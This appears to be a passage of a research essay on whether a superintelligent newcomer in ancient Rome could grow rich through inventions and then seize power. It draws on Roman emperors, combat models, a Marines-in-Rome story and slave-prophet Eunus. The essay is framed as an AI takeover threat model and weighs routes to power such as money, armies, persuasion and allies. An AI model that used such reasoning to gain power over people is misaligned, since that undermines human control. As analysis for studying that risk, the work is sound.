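| Method | What 24 hours of pumping uses | Cost in denarii |
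|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engine | 3.6 tonnes of firewood | 1,400 |
| Horses | Hay and barley for 28 to 33 animals | 750 to 900 |
| Hired labourers | Wages for about 170 men | 4,200, plus their food |
| Slaves | Wheat for about 170 men | 1,100, plus other food, clothing and guards |

These figures exclude the cost of buying the horses, the slaves and the engine. A Newcomen engine cost about £1,200, or 24,000 days' pay for an English labourer earning a shilling a day.

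So even on firewood, the engine costs much less to run than hired men, but more than horses. Roman horses were probably weaker than Watt's standard, which would narrow the gap. With animals two-thirds as strong, the fodder would cost 1,100 to 1,300 denarii. But hauling wood to the mine cost up to 20 denarii a mile for each wagonload, so using a forest five miles away could raise the engine's daily cost to about 2,300 denarii. The engine would burn 1,300 tonnes of wood a year and soon use up the nearest trees. Devereaux's conclusion holds for Newcomen's engine, as long as the mine owner can get horses.

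But a person from the future could skip Newcomen's engine and start with Watt's, which condensed the steam in a separate cold vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. *The Cornish Pumping Engine* gives the average for Watt's engines as 17 to 20 million foot-pounds per bushel. Firewood for one of them would cost about 400 denarii a day, half as much as feeding the horses. British engineers took more than fifty years to get from Newcomen's design to Watt's, and they needed cheap coal to keep the inefficient engines running in the meantime.

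The engine's cylinder would also be hard to make. Watt's piston had no layer of water on top to seal it, so the cylinder had to be much rounder than in earlier engines. Watt got satisfactory cylinders only when the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine to bore them in the 1770s, after doing similar work on cannon. The newcomer would have to make such a machine first, along with hard cutting tools and a waterwheel to drive it. Customers would also be scarce, because Devereaux notes that Rome had few industries ready to use cheap mechanical power, and no machine that could spin many threads at once. That leaves the mines, and the state owned the great gold mines of north-western Spain, so the newcomer's best customer would be the emperor.

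### Time that knowledge can save

Newcomen spent about fourteen years on his engine, much of that finding out things that are now in any history of steam power. He cooled the cylinder from the outside until cold water leaked in through a hole in the piston and the engine suddenly made several quick strokes. He also thought that a boiler produced steam in proportion to the water in it, but the output depends on the area that the fire heats. His early boilers were therefore tall and narrow, and kept running out of steam. Rolt and Allen also describe how engines gradually lost power and stopped because each charge of steam carried in a little air, which built up until a small valve was added to let it out.

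Smeaton improved the steam engine by building a test engine at home and running 130 tests, changing one factor at a time, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *smeaton vs watt race to improve the steam engine*. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reports that he got nearly 50 per cent more work from the same coal just by correcting the proportions of the parts. Someone who remembers Smeaton's results can skip the tests. A very good reasoner who doesn't know them might choose better tests and need fewer, but would still have to build the engine and run it.

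The first steam engine in America gives an idea of how long the rest takes. In June 1753 Josiah Hornblower, who came from a family of engine builders, sailed from London for a copper mine in New Jersey with a full set of engine parts and spares. The design was forty years old and he knew how to put it together. The voyage took three months, and the parts were at the mine by the end of September. Hornblower still needed stone from the mountains for the engine house, trees for the beam and clay for bricks, and the accounts record 211 days of carting. The engine started work in March 1755.

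That took nearly a year and a half for an expert who arrived with the metalwork finished. In Rome the newcomer would also have to buy the copper and tin, build a furnace big enough to cast the cylinder, and find men to work it. The newcomer could explain the casting to a founder in an afternoon, but the founder would still have to learn what the metal looks like when it is ready to pour and how a mould that size cracks, and might ruin a cylinder learning each.

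Rivals would face the same delays, so the inventor would have a lead of some years, but it wouldn't last. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project, engineers had built about 110 Newcomen engines in Britain and abroad by 1733, even though a patent restricted who could build them. Rome had no patents to slow rivals down. Rolt and Allen note that two writers of the time convinced themselves that they could have done better once they had seen how the engine worked.

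### Printing

Printing needs much less: metal type, an ink that sticks to it, a press, and something cheap to print on. Rome had lead and tin for the type and lampblack and oil for the ink, and Romans already used screw presses on grapes and olives. They had no paper. Papyrus is ridged and cracks when folded, and parchment was expensive. But the newcomer would know how to make paper from linen rags, which Rome had in quantity, by beating them to pulp and lifting the sheets out on a fine mesh. A few years of trial and error might be enough to start printing.

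The small number of readers was a harder limit. The historian William Harris estimated that fewer than 15 per cent of people in the Roman world could read, but they included most of the rich, who paid well for books. Rome had 28 libraries in the fourth century, and History of Information's *Stichometry* describes a book trade so well established that Diocletian's edict set copyists' pay by the hundred lines, with a line of Virgil as the standard length. The best handwriting earned 25 denarii per hundred lines. Virgil's *Aeneid* has about 9,900 lines, so copying it at that rate cost nearly 2,500 denarii, or a hundred days of a farm labourer's wages. At the edict's rate of 40 denarii for eight leaves, the parchment cost roughly 800 denarii, so most of the price was for handwriting, which a press would make unnecessary.

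Printing looks like a sound business, but Johannes Gutenberg lost much of his to his backer. He was experimenting by about 1439 and finished printing his Bible around 1455, when the backer, Johann Fust, sued him for the money he had borrowed and took over much of the equipment. By 1500 there were presses in more than 200 European towns. Gutenberg had solved a problem that no one else in Europe had, but the profit went to Fust and then to hundreds of imitators. The newcomer, knowing this history, could write a better contract, but would have trouble enforcing it without legal standing.

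### The horse collar

The estate plan counted on the horse collar to raise harvests. The idea goes back to Richard Lefebvre des Noëttes, a French cavalry officer who tested what he took to be ancient harness in the early twentieth century and found that it choked horses when they pulled. If he was right, the Romans had wasted most of a horse's strength for centuries, and any saddler could have fixed the problem with wood, leather and straw.

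In the 1970s Jean Spruytte repeated the tests with harness that followed ancient pictures and surviving pieces more closely. The strap stayed on the chest and the horses breathed normally. Later researchers confirmed that horses in this harness could pull nearly as much as with a modern collar. The collar's lower point of attachment does make horses more useful for ploughing, but Roman farmers ploughed with oxen, which pull well in a yoke and need little grain.

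The collar is by far the easiest of the four inventions to make, and would take only days. It would also earn the least, and a neighbour could copy it after seeing it. Alexander's newcomer would have known about Spruytte's tests, but most of the entrants who recommended the collar didn't. People may also recommend other "simple" improvements that look obvious two thousand years later without knowing the relevant evidence.

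### Penicillin

One entrant thought penicillin alone would make the newcomer the richest person in Rome. In February 1941 a team at Oxford gave the drug to their first seriously ill patient, Albert Alexander, a policeman with a spreading infection of the face and eyes. He improved within a day. The team had so little penicillin that they recovered some from his urine and injected it again, but they ran out after five days, and he died in March.

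The penicillin researchers worked in a university laboratory with refrigeration and solvents, and included several of the best biochemists in Britain. They knew what they were looking for and had been growing the mould for more than a year in hundreds of custom-made pottery vessels. The mould took days to grow and produced only traces of penicillin, which broke down in warmth or acid. Over the next three years, American factories produced large supplies using steel tanks, sterile air, a more productive mould from a melon, and a feed made from maize, which did not grow in the Roman world.

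The newcomer could save time by searching melons from the start. Boiling vessels to kill other microbes is easy, and Roman potters could have copied the Oxford trays. Purifying the drug and injecting it would be much harder, but a cruder method might still work for some patients. In 1930 Cecil Paine, a doctor in Sheffield, washed the infected eyes of several babies with unpurified fluid from the mould, and most recovered. Paine gave up because the mould's output was unreliable. A Roman healer whose wash sometimes saved a child's sight would gain a reputation. Rivals could not learn the method by watching, though they might steal some of the mould.

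A reputation for healing could bring a man money and status in Rome. In 23 BC the freedman Antonius Musa treated Augustus with cold baths after other doctors had given up, and Augustus recovered. According to Cassius Dio, Musa received a large sum of money and the right to wear a gold ring, normally a mark of the equestrian class. This was a great rise for a former slave, but he remained a doctor. He later tried the same treatment on the emperor's nephew Marcellus, who died.

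### Choosing what Rome could make

One could reply that a better mind would start with what local carpenters and potters could already do, and pick whatever gave the largest gain for the fewest missing steps. It would never start with steam or penicillin. The iPhone argument doesn't rebut this reply, because it only rules out inventions that require many missing steps.

The spinning wheel is a good candidate. The Romans spun all their thread by hand with a spindle, and Devereaux estimates that spinning took 80 per cent or more of the labour of making cloth. Diocletian's edict set maximum prices of 16 denarii for a pound of the cheapest combed flax and 72 for a pound of the cheapest linen yarn, so most of the yarn's price was the cost of turning flax into thread. A spinning wheel is made of wood, and a carpenter cost 50 denarii a day plus his keep. Devereaux's labour figure suggests that Roman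 looms could have used all the thread that wheels would produce, although he argues that they were too slow. If 100 hours of work on cloth include 80 of spinning, a wheel that triples the spinner's speed cuts the total to about 47 hours, and spinning still takes longer than weaving.

The Roots of Progress argues that one reason Rome was far from industrialising is that it was nowhere near the limit of what simple wooden tools could do. This would help a newcomer who knew modern technology, because many easy improvements would still be available. The newcomer could also distil wine, or treat severe diarrhoea with a drink of boiled water, salt and honey, which would save many lives and require no special equipment.

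The same qualities that make these inventions suitable also make them easy to copy. Any carpenter who saw a spinning wheel could build one, and within a few years the gain would go to everyone who wore clothes rather than to the inventor. The inventor would have to earn enough before then. That is plausible, because a lead of two or three years in yarn or brandy would bring in money to pay for the next workshop. A superior mind should excel at choosing products well and having the next one ready when the first is no longer profitable.

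The newcomer would also have to convince other people that the medical inventions work. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors of a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among the mothers fell from more than 10 per cent to about 2. Although the method was cheap and he had the figures, many senior colleagues rejected his explanation. He lost his post and died in an asylum. Semmelweis was notoriously bad at persuasion. The newcomer would be good at it, but success would then depend more on that skill than on the invention.

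The reply therefore succeeds against the iPhone argument, but it falls well short of showing that a newcomer could become emperor. A shrewd newcomer could probably make an equestrian's fortune from inventions, and perhaps a senator's, but would then be one of many rich people in the empire, and more vulnerable than most.

### The inventor and the emperor

The usual example of that danger is the glassmaker whom Tiberius supposedly killed for making an unbreakable vessel, though versions of the story differ. In Petronius's comic novel the *Satyricon*, a boastful freedman tells it over dinner and says that if the secret had got out, gold would have been worth no more than mud. In Pliny's version, the authorities destroyed the craftsman's workshop to protect the value of metals. In Cassius Dio's, the man is an architect who had straightened a leaning colonnade. Tiberius paid him but banished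 him out of envy, and killed him only when he came back and mended a broken goblet with his hands. No such glass has survived from antiquity. The story is poor evidence about Tiberius, but it suggests that Romans found it easy to believe an emperor would kill a man for a useful discovery.

Suetonius tells a gentler story about Vespasian, who ruled from AD 69 to 79. An engineer offered to move some heavy columns to the Capitol at little cost. Vespasian rewarded him generously but declined to use the device, saying that he had to let the poor earn their food.

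Two well-known stories about a modern man sent into the past have opposite outcomes. In the first, L. Sprague de Camp's novel *Lest Darkness Fall*, the archaeologist Martin Padway arrives in Rome in AD 535. He teaches a Syrian banker to calculate with Arabic numerals, borrows money from him, and distils brandy. He goes on to set up a printing press, a newspaper and a line of signal towers, and ends up directing the government of Italy. He fails to make gunpowder and mechanical clocks, which roughly matches the limit that the Roman evidence suggests. His rise to power also depends on rescuing a deposed king and on knowing from history what the enemy's general will do.

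In Poul Anderson's *The Man Who Came Early*, lightning sends Gerald Roberts, an American soldier, back in time to Iceland around the year 1000. He has studied engineering and carries a pistol. When he tries to help at the forge, he ruins the work because he has never used such simple tools. The ships he proposes would be useless to people who have to drag theirs up a beach. He shoots a man in a duel, doesn't understand the law about killings, becomes an outlaw, and dies fighting after his ammunition runs out.

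Anderson's hero, Roberts, knows at least as much technology as de Camp's Padway. But Padway speaks some Latin, is in a city full of customers, has a product that people want as soon as they taste it, and meets a banker in his first days there. Roberts is staying with a kind farmer who could use more help on the farm but has no use for an engineer.

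## Strength, name and money: how Maximinus, Octavian and Didius Julianus came to rule Rome

An inventor who got rich in Rome would still have to turn the money into power over other people. Three emperors make a good comparison because each is famous for a different asset. Maximinus Thrax had enormous physical strength, Octavian (the future Augustus) had Julius Caesar's name, and Didius Julianus had money. Maximinus ruled for three years, Octavian for more than forty, and Julianus for 66 days.

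### Maximinus: strength

Of the three, Maximinus started in the position most like the newcomer's. He came from a half-barbarian family in a remote part of Thrace, roughly modern Bulgaria, and herded sheep as a boy. The Greek historian Herodian, whose *History of the Roman Empire* covers events of his own lifetime, says the army drafted Maximinus into the cavalry because of his size and strength. According to Herodian, he then rose through all the ranks to command armies and govern provinces, and was the first man to reach the throne from such humble origins. Herodian adds that even the best Greek athletes and barbarian warriors could not easily have matched him.

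Wilder stories about Maximinus come from the *Historia Augusta*, a later, anonymous and partly fictional set of imperial biographies. According to the history website Imperium Romanum, it has him eating up to 27 kilograms of meat and drinking 21 litres of wine a day. *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, a Victorian reference work, still gave his height as over eight feet. The author of the *Historia Augusta* used Herodian's history, as the website Livius notes, but also made up a good deal, so these details are very weak evidence.

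Even Herodian's version needs some caution, because people told the story of the giant shepherd to belittle an emperor of low birth. Strength got Maximinus into the army, but soldiers wanted him as emperor largely because of how he trained recruits, a job the emperor Alexander Severus had given him. He showed each man in person what to do and handed out gifts, and the recruits came to admire him. They despised Alexander, who had been timid in war and let his mother run the government. They also expected a new emperor to be more generous than one who had been secure for years.

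In early 235 the recruits put a purple cloak on Maximinus at the drill field. He threw it off, but they threatened him with their swords and he agreed to become emperor. Herodian doesn't know whether Maximinus had arranged the scene. Either way, his next moves were shrewd. He doubled the men's rations, cancelled all punishments, and marched on Alexander's nearby camp before the news reached it. Alexander's troops deserted him, and Maximinus's men killed him.

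The army of AD 1 didn't offer this route. Under Augustus, a Thracian shepherd could have joined only the auxiliaries, and even a citizen of humble birth could not expect to command a legion, so the strongest man in the empire would probably have retired as a junior officer. By 235 nearly all free inhabitants of the empire were citizens, and professional officers were taking over commands that had once gone to senators.

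Strength remained useful to Maximinus after he became emperor. During a campaign in Germany, his army stopped at the edge of a swamp where the enemy had taken refuge. Maximinus rode in, although the water came above his horse's belly, and began killing the men who faced him. His soldiers were ashamed to let their emperor fight alone, so they followed him and won. He then ordered huge paintings of the scene for the front of the senate house in Rome.

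He was much worse at judging what would make people rebel. He killed or exiled prominent men on slight charges and took their property. Herodian thought ordinary people didn't mind this, and some enjoyed it. But then Maximinus seized the money that cities had set aside for welfare and festivals and melted down temple offerings, and even his soldiers heard complaints from their relatives. In 238 a treasury official in Africa was trying to ruin some rich young men, and they killed him. They then burst in on the governor, Gordian, who was about eighty, and made him choose between becoming emperor and dying on the spot. A neighbouring governor crushed the revolt within weeks, but the Senate had already joined it and now chose two emperors of its own.

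Maximinus marched on Italy with a huge army and got as far as Aquileia, a trading city near the head of the Adriatic. According to Herodian, its people had repaired their wall and stored enough food for a long siege. Maximinus's men had destroyed the crops, vines and fruit trees outside, and the Senate had blocked the roads and harbours, so the besiegers went hungry. Around noon one day, while the emperor was resting, a group of soldiers who had left wives and children near Rome went to his tent and killed him and his son, with the help of his own bodyguard.

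### Octavian: a name

Octavian was 18 and studying on the far side of the Adriatic when a group of senators murdered Julius Caesar, his great-uncle, in March 44 BC. He was often ill. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Augustus* that Octavian had followed Caesar to Spain the year before, after barely recovering from a serious illness, and had survived a shipwreck and travelled on roads full of enemies. Caesar was impressed. In his will, which Suetonius also describes, he left Octavian three-quarters of his estate, adopted him and gave him his name. Two other relatives, now little-known, shared the remaining quarter but did not get the name.

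Thousands of Caesar's veterans had received land or money from him, or hoped to, and many wanted revenge for his death. Octavian's rival Mark Antony called him a boy who owed everything to his name. Cicero replied in his *Philippics*, a series of speeches against Antony, that Octavian did owe everything to it, "and nobly is he paying it".

Caesar had left 300 sesterces to every citizen in Rome, but Antony had taken Caesar's money and wouldn't hand it over. According to Plutarch's *Regum et imperatorum apophthegmata*, a collection of rulers' sayings, Octavian put his own family property up for auction to pay the legacies. He later wrote in the *Res Gestae* that at least 250,000 people received such gifts, so the total was at least 75 million sesterces, or 83,000 years' pay for a legionary. The payments won him gratitude, which made Caesar's name more useful to him.

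The newcomer could copy Octavian's generosity but not his name. That same spring, a man in Rome claimed to be the grandson of the general Marius, and so a relative of Caesar by marriage. He gathered a following by calling for revenge for Caesar's murder, and Antony executed him without trial.

Octavian showed judgement in how he used his inheritance. When the news reached him, he considered appealing to the nearest legions but decided it was too soon. Instead he went to Rome and claimed the estate, although his stepfather, a former consul, strongly opposed it. According to Suetonius, he then paid for games in Caesar's honour that the responsible officials were afraid to hold, hired assassins to kill Antony and, when that failed, raised an army of veterans. Cicero wrote in a letter that Octavian was offering them 500 denarii each, more than two years' pay. The Senate needed troops against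 Antony, so it gave this private army legal standing.

The Senate's two consuls beat Antony in northern Italy, but both died in the campaign, which left their 19-year-old colleague, Octavian, with the army. Some people suspected him of killing them. When he heard that senators were talking of getting rid of him, he changed sides. He marched on Rome and sent a party of soldiers to demand the consulship. When the senators hesitated, a centurion showed them the hilt of his sword and said, "This will make him consul, if you do not."

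Octavian was a poor general. At Philippi in 42 BC, where he and Antony fought Caesar's murderers, he was ill in his tent. Suetonius says he left it only because a friend's dream had warned him to, shortly before the enemy overran the camp. In the war for Sicily he lost two fleets to storms, and just before the decisive sea battle he fell so deeply asleep that his friends had to wake him to give the signal. Marcus Agrippa, a friend from an obscure family, won that battle for him and later commanded the fleet that beat Antony at Actium in 31 BC. Octavian picked a man who was much better at war than he was, and gave him so many honours that Agrippa never had a good reason to turn on him.

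Octavian's name continued to help him throughout his rise. After the Sicilian war, his ally Lepidus, who had some twenty legions, demanded first place. The historian Velleius Paterculus describes Octavian walking into Lepidus's camp unarmed and in a cloak, bringing nothing but his name. Somebody put a spear through the cloak, but the legions went over to Octavian.

No single step in this required genius. Octavian was patient, ruthless and good at seeing what other people needed from him. He disliked taking big risks for small gains, which he compared to fishing with a golden hook, since no catch could make up for losing it. A famous name alone did not guarantee success. Sextus Pompeius was the son of Pompey the Great and had a fleet and a cause of his own, but Agrippa defeated him off Sicily. Yet every serious contender had a famous family or a high command before these wars began, so the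 wars are evidence only that judgement helped among people who already had other advantages.

Octavian also needed luck. Besides the danger at Philippi, Suetonius says that a mob of angry soldiers nearly killed Octavian, gladiators almost cut him off in a sally, he once escaped with a single ship, he was nearly captured on a beach, a slave attacked him, and a storm broke his ship's rudder. If each of these seven dangers had a 10 per cent chance of killing him, he had about a 48 per cent chance of surviving them all. A more intelligent man might have avoided the beach, where Octavian mistook the enemy's ships for his own, but it is harder to see how he could have prevented the slave's attack.

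### Julianus: money

Didius Julianus was a rich former consul whose chance to rule came in March 193. The emperor Pertinax had reigned for 87 days and had tried to discipline the Praetorian Guard. About 200 guardsmen broke into the palace with drawn swords. Pertinax went out to talk to them, and according to the *Roman History* of the senator Cassius Dio, all but one looked at the ground and put their swords away. The remaining man stabbed him, and the others joined in.

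Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, was already in the guards' camp, trying to get himself made emperor. Julianus came to the gate and started bidding against him, while soldiers carried the offers back and forth. The bidding had reached 20,000 sesterces a man when Julianus jumped to 25,000, shouting the figure and holding up his fingers. He also warned the guards that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax. This was his cleverest move, because Sulpicianus could not remove that fear by offering more money. The guards let Julianus in and declared him emperor.

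At that price, a guard of 5,000 to 10,000 men would have cost 125 to 250 million sesterces. The newcomer who made a million sesterces, the minimum fortune for a senator, from spinning wheels and brandy could have bought 40 guardsmen.

Julianus had misjudged what he was buying. The guard controlled the city of Rome, but the frontier armies were many times larger, and three governors, Severus in Pannonia on the Danube, Niger in Syria and Albinus in Britain, each commanded three legions. The people of Rome hated Julianus, and when he offered a crowd money, they shouted that they wouldn't take it. Herodian says that he had exaggerated his wealth and couldn't pay the guards in full, and that when he finally raised some money, they treated it as an overdue debt. Dio doesn't mention a default, and he isn't a neutral witness, since he had often argued in court that Julianus was guilty of various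 offences. But both accounts agree that the money bought little support.

Severus kept Albinus quiet by naming him Caesar, in effect his junior partner and heir, and marched on Rome while Niger was still enjoying himself in Antioch. Julianus prepared parade elephants for war, but they threw off their riders. He also put stronger doors on the palace. Severus wrote to the guards that they would come to no harm if they handed over Pertinax's killers, and they did. The Senate condemned Julianus to death, and a soldier killed him in the palace.

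Severus then invited the guards to parade without weapons, surrounded them, and dismissed them all. In Herodian's version of his speech, he tells them they can now see that he is superior in intelligence, size of army and number of supporters. Herodian composed his speeches himself, but this is a fair list of the advantages Severus had.

Severus's victory is some evidence that intelligence helps when other things are equal. Dio calls him the shrewdest of the three governors, and they had the same number of legions under their direct command. But Severus had other advantages. Pannonia is far closer to Rome than Syria is, and the other armies on the Rhine and Danube soon backed him. Dio also knew who had won when he wrote, and people tend to find winners shrewd. Still, Niger wasted the Roman crowd's enthusiasm for him, and Albinus believed a promise that Severus had no intention of keeping.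 Severus later destroyed them both and died of illness after nearly 18 years in power.

### One strong man against a legion

Maximinus was strong only by human standards, so comparing him with a superintelligence is unfair. Suppose instead that the newcomer has an ordinary mind and a body far beyond any athlete's, and that he has to fight a legion of 5,000 men.

The soldiers who killed Maximinus bore out Hobbes's remark, in chapter 13 of *The Leviathan*, that the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining forces. Hobbes did not conclude that planning matters more than strength, even though both methods rely mainly on the mind. In the same chapter he says that minds are even more equal than bodies, leaving aside science and skill with words, because practical wisdom comes from experience, and equal time gives people equal experience of the things they work at. This reasoning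 is least convincing for a superintelligence, which would learn far more than people do from the same years.

Hobbes was also thinking of human strength, and perhaps a strong enough man could beat everyone who joined against him. A simple model gives some idea of how strong he would have to be. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the losses in a battle, which he used to explain why armies should concentrate their forces (Johnson 1990, *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*). The equations come in two versions, and both need a measure of effectiveness. For a single fighter, this combines how fast he disables opponents with how much injury he can withstand.

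Lanchester's linear law applies when men fight in single combat while the others wait their turn. A side's fighting strength is then its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by their number. Against 5,000 equal soldiers, the strong man needs to be 5,000 times as effective as any of them, so that each duel uses up only one five-thousandth of his strength. He could do this by killing about 71 times as fast as an ordinary soldier and being about 71 times as hard to kill, since 71 × 71 is roughly 5,000.

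The square law applies when everyone on both sides can attack at once. If one side has *R* fighters who each disable enemies at a rate *r*, and the other has *G* fighters who each do so at a rate *g*, then *G* falls at the rate *rR* and *R* falls at the rate *gG*. The quantities *rR*² and *gG*² therefore both fall at the rate 2*rgRG*, so the difference between them never changes, and the side that starts with the larger quantity wins. One man against 5,000 needs *r* to be more than 5,000², or 25 million, times *g*. He would have that advantage if, for example, he killed more than 5,000 times as fast as each soldier and was 5,000 times as hard to kill.

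Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more people. The model treats the strong man like a shrinking army, so he hits less hard as his wounds add up. If he could fight at full strength until he dropped, half as much, or 12.5 million, would be enough.

A real fight with a legion would fall somewhere between the two laws. Perhaps eight swordsmen can reach one man at once. If he keeps his full strength to the end, he has to be 40,000 times as effective as a single legionary. If he stays in the open, where 200 men are close enough to throw javelins, he has to be about a million times as effective. If he stands in a doorway where only one man can reach him, he has to be 5,000 times as effective. Choosing the doorway over the open ground therefore helps him as much as becoming 200 times stronger, and it takes only a little thought.

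The model has serious limits. It averages over many small encounters, and the National Academies warn that such averages become unreliable in small engagements, where each fighter's exact position matters. The equations also leave out fear, sleep, surprise and supplies. The Dupuy Institute, which collects historical data on combat, found little support for the square law in battles from 1600 to 1991. It also reports that the ratio of forces is a poor guide to who will win.

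Some of these omitted factors would help the strong man. Soldiers who had watched him kill fifty of their friends would probably run long before he reached the five-thousandth. At Carthage in 238, Gordian's supporters broke at once although they outnumbered the trained troops attacking them, and more of them died in the crush than from enemy weapons. Other factors would hurt him, because he has to eat and sleep, and the legion can come back at night or poison his well. So the figure of 25 million isn't a prediction. Still, a man so badly outnumbered could need an absurd amount of strength to beat one legion, and the empire had 27 more.

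### How far strength reaches

The man who fights the legion can be in only one place, however strong he is, while a good plan can improve how every soldier fights. If better orders make each of 5,000 soldiers 10 per cent more effective, the person who gave the orders has added the equivalent of 500 men without fighting.

Planning can also change which forces meet. Under the square law, 5,000 soldiers would lose to 7,000 equally good ones who attack together, since 25 million is less than 49 million. But if their general catches the 7,000 in two separate groups of 3,500, each group has a strength of 12.25 million, which makes 24.5 million in total. The smaller army beats one group and then the other, and has about 700 men left. This wouldn't work in hand-to-hand fighting under the linear law, because 5,000 is less than 7,000 however he divides the enemy. He would need another advantage, such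 as the enemy's hunger, which is how the defenders of Italy beat Maximinus.

All this depends on having soldiers who obey, and the newcomer begins with none. Here strength has an advantage that intelligence lacks. Anyone can see it, on the first day, without understanding anything. A strong stranger can find work carrying loads, is less likely to be robbed, and has a better chance of living through a fever or a hard winter. In an army he gains a reputation. Maximinus's recruits copied him because he could do what he asked of them, and in the swamp his courage brought thousands of men in after him. Strength can act through other people too, then, but only by example, and only on those who are close enough to see it or who have heard the story. (Taller people are still somewhat more likely to become leaders today.)

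Severus's body also helped him win, though he was not a giant. Herodian describes him as physically tough and quick to understand. On the march to Rome he slept in an ordinary army tent and ate what his soldiers ate, and they respected him for it. A superintelligence with an ordinary body could do the same if it stayed healthy.

### A Marine unit in 23 BC

Modern weapons come closer than muscle to the strength the square law requires. In 2011 a Reddit user asked whether a battalion or expeditionary unit of US Marines could destroy the Roman Empire under Augustus. James Erwin, an Iowan who wrote software manuals, answered with a story, *Rome Sweet Rome*, which became so popular that a film studio bought the rights. In the opening, which Longreads reprints, part of an airbase in Afghanistan appears in a field on the west bank of the Tiber, with nearly all the unit's vehicles still stripped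 down for air transport.

Gun Digest's *Marines vs. Roman Army* puts 2,200 Marines against 330,000 Roman soldiers, or 150 Romans to each Marine. That ratio would hardly matter in an open battle. Hot Air's *Could a single Marine unit have destroyed the Roman empire?* (2011) quotes the historian Adrian Goldsworthy as saying that Roman armour would be useless against a rifle round, and might even make the wound worse by distorting the bullet. The Marines could start killing from several hundred metres away, while a legionary had to get within javelin range. All of the Marines could fight while almost none of the Romans could, which is a better position than either side has under the square law.

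But nobody could send the Marines more ammunition. If all 2,200 carried a rifleman's usual 210 rounds, they would have 462,000, or 1.4 for each Roman soldier. The unit would bring more in reserve, along with machine guns and grenades, but it would also run out of fuel and spare parts. Each battle would weaken the Marines, while Rome could recruit from an empire of some 50 million people. Kruel's hundred experts with machine guns would have the same problem.

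Goldsworthy thinks the Marines would probably lose in the long run (The Dish, *Could A Single Marine Unit Take Down The Roman Empire?*, 2011). They could beat the army nearest to Rome and discredit the emperor, which might start a civil war or lead some regions to break away. But there would be too few Marines to control Rome, a city of about a million people, let alone the empire.

Erwin's Marines get around this by joining forces with a Roman named Murena against Augustus (WBUR, 2018). Suetonius lists a Varro Murena among the real plotters against Augustus at about that time. A Roman ally could provide food, information, recruits and a claim to rule that other Romans might accept. In return, the Marines would give him a few terrifying victories before the ammunition ran out. Their best use of overwhelming force is therefore to win a political bargain while their ammunition lasts, and someone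 has to be clever enough to see this early and choose the right Roman.

### How emperors died

Julianus and Maximinus died violently, as many Roman emperors did. In a 2019 paper, Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer at Georgia Tech, found that 43 of the 69 rulers of the unified empire (62 per cent), from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, met violent deaths. Saleh compared their chances to Russian roulette with four bullets in the revolver, according to Live Science's *Roman Emperors Were More Likely Than Gladiators to Die Gruesome Deaths*.

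Saleh studied how long emperors ruled before a violent death, much as an engineer studies how long machine parts last before they fail. The risk was highest in the first year, fell over the next seven, and rose again after about twelve years, Courthouse News reports. Machine parts show a similar pattern because faulty ones fail early and the rest eventually wear out. A later study, described by the Brazilian research agency FAPESP, also found a high risk at the start and a jump after year 13. By its count, only one in four western emperors died naturally. Ancient writers often disagree about causes of death, so the exact percentages depend on which of them one believes.

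These figures cover only people who had already gained the throne. They don't measure the odds of gaining it, because nobody counted the ambitious men who failed, most of whom left no record. They do show that becoming emperor and remaining emperor were separate problems. Six men held the title in 238, and five of them were dead by the end of the summer, all by violence or suicide. Maximinus would probably count as a winner under Alexander's rules for the 2012 contest, but he didn't keep control, so his reign falls short of a takeover.

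The average risk would fall after the first year even if no emperor's position improved. Suppose that half of new emperors are weak, with a 50 per cent chance of being killed each year, and half are secure, with a 5 per cent chance. The average risk in the first year is 27.5 per cent. By the fifth year most of the weak ones are dead, and the average risk for those who remain is about 8 per cent, although each man faces the same danger as before. Emperors who survived the first year may also have become safer, since they had time to replace officers and reward supporters. We can't tell from Saleh's curve alone whether they learned to hold power or had been good at it, or well placed, from the start.

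## Winning followers by words: two ancient prophets and the AI persuasion experiments

Before they tried to rule, Maximinus had an army career, Octavian had a famous name and Julianus had a fortune. A newcomer with none of these has to talk people into helping. Several entrants in the 2012 contest planned to start a religion for this purpose, and two real outsiders in the Roman world came close to doing it.

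### Eunus

Eunus was a Syrian slave who belonged to Antigenes, a rich man in the Sicilian town of Enna. In the 130s BC he led the largest slave revolt Rome had yet faced. The fullest account is by the Greek historian Diodorus Siculus, in *A. Sicily 136-132 BCE*. Diodorus despised Eunus and wrote about a century after the revolt, and only excerpts of his account survive.

Eunus first built a reputation as a prophet. He claimed that the gods told him the future in dreams, and later that he saw and heard them while awake. Some of his predictions came true by chance, and people talked about those and forgot the rest. A man who makes twenty predictions, each with a one-in-four chance of coming true, will get five right on average and has a 0.3 per cent chance of getting them all wrong.

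He then began putting something burning inside a nutshell with a hole at each end, holding it in his mouth, and blowing out sparks and flames as he prophesied. He also said that a Syrian goddess had promised to make him king. Antigenes found this so funny that he had Eunus perform at dinner parties. Guests asked how he would treat them when he was king, and handed him meat from the table so that he would remember them. Because they took his claim as a joke, a slave could announce that he meant to take power and go unpunished.

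Some slaves of another rich man, Damophilus, had meanwhile decided to kill their master. Damophilus branded and beat his slaves, and when some of them asked him for clothes, he told them to rob travellers. The plotters asked Eunus whether the gods approved. He said yes, provided they acted at once. About 400 slaves swore oaths to each other over sacrificed animals, armed themselves with whatever they had, and broke into Enna around midnight, with Eunus in front breathing fire. The slaves in the town joined them.

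The rebels dragged Damophilus to the theatre, where he pleaded for his life. He was winning over much of the crowd when two men who hated him ran up and killed him with a sword and an axe. Persuading much of the crowd was not enough to save him, because anyone with a weapon who remained unpersuaded could still kill him.

The crowd then made Eunus king. According to Diodorus, they chose him for his miracles, such as breathing fire, for having started the revolt, and because his name sounded like the Greek for "well-disposed", rather than for courage or generalship. He appointed the cleverest men as advisers, among them a Greek named Achaeus, who was good at both planning and fighting. When Achaeus told the rebels that their violence would bring punishment, Eunus rewarded him with a house. A bandit called Cleon, who had raised 5,000 men elsewhere on the island, also agreed to serve under Eunus,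 although the Romans had hoped the two would fight each other. Eunus then commanded both the best planner and the most experienced fighter in the revolt.

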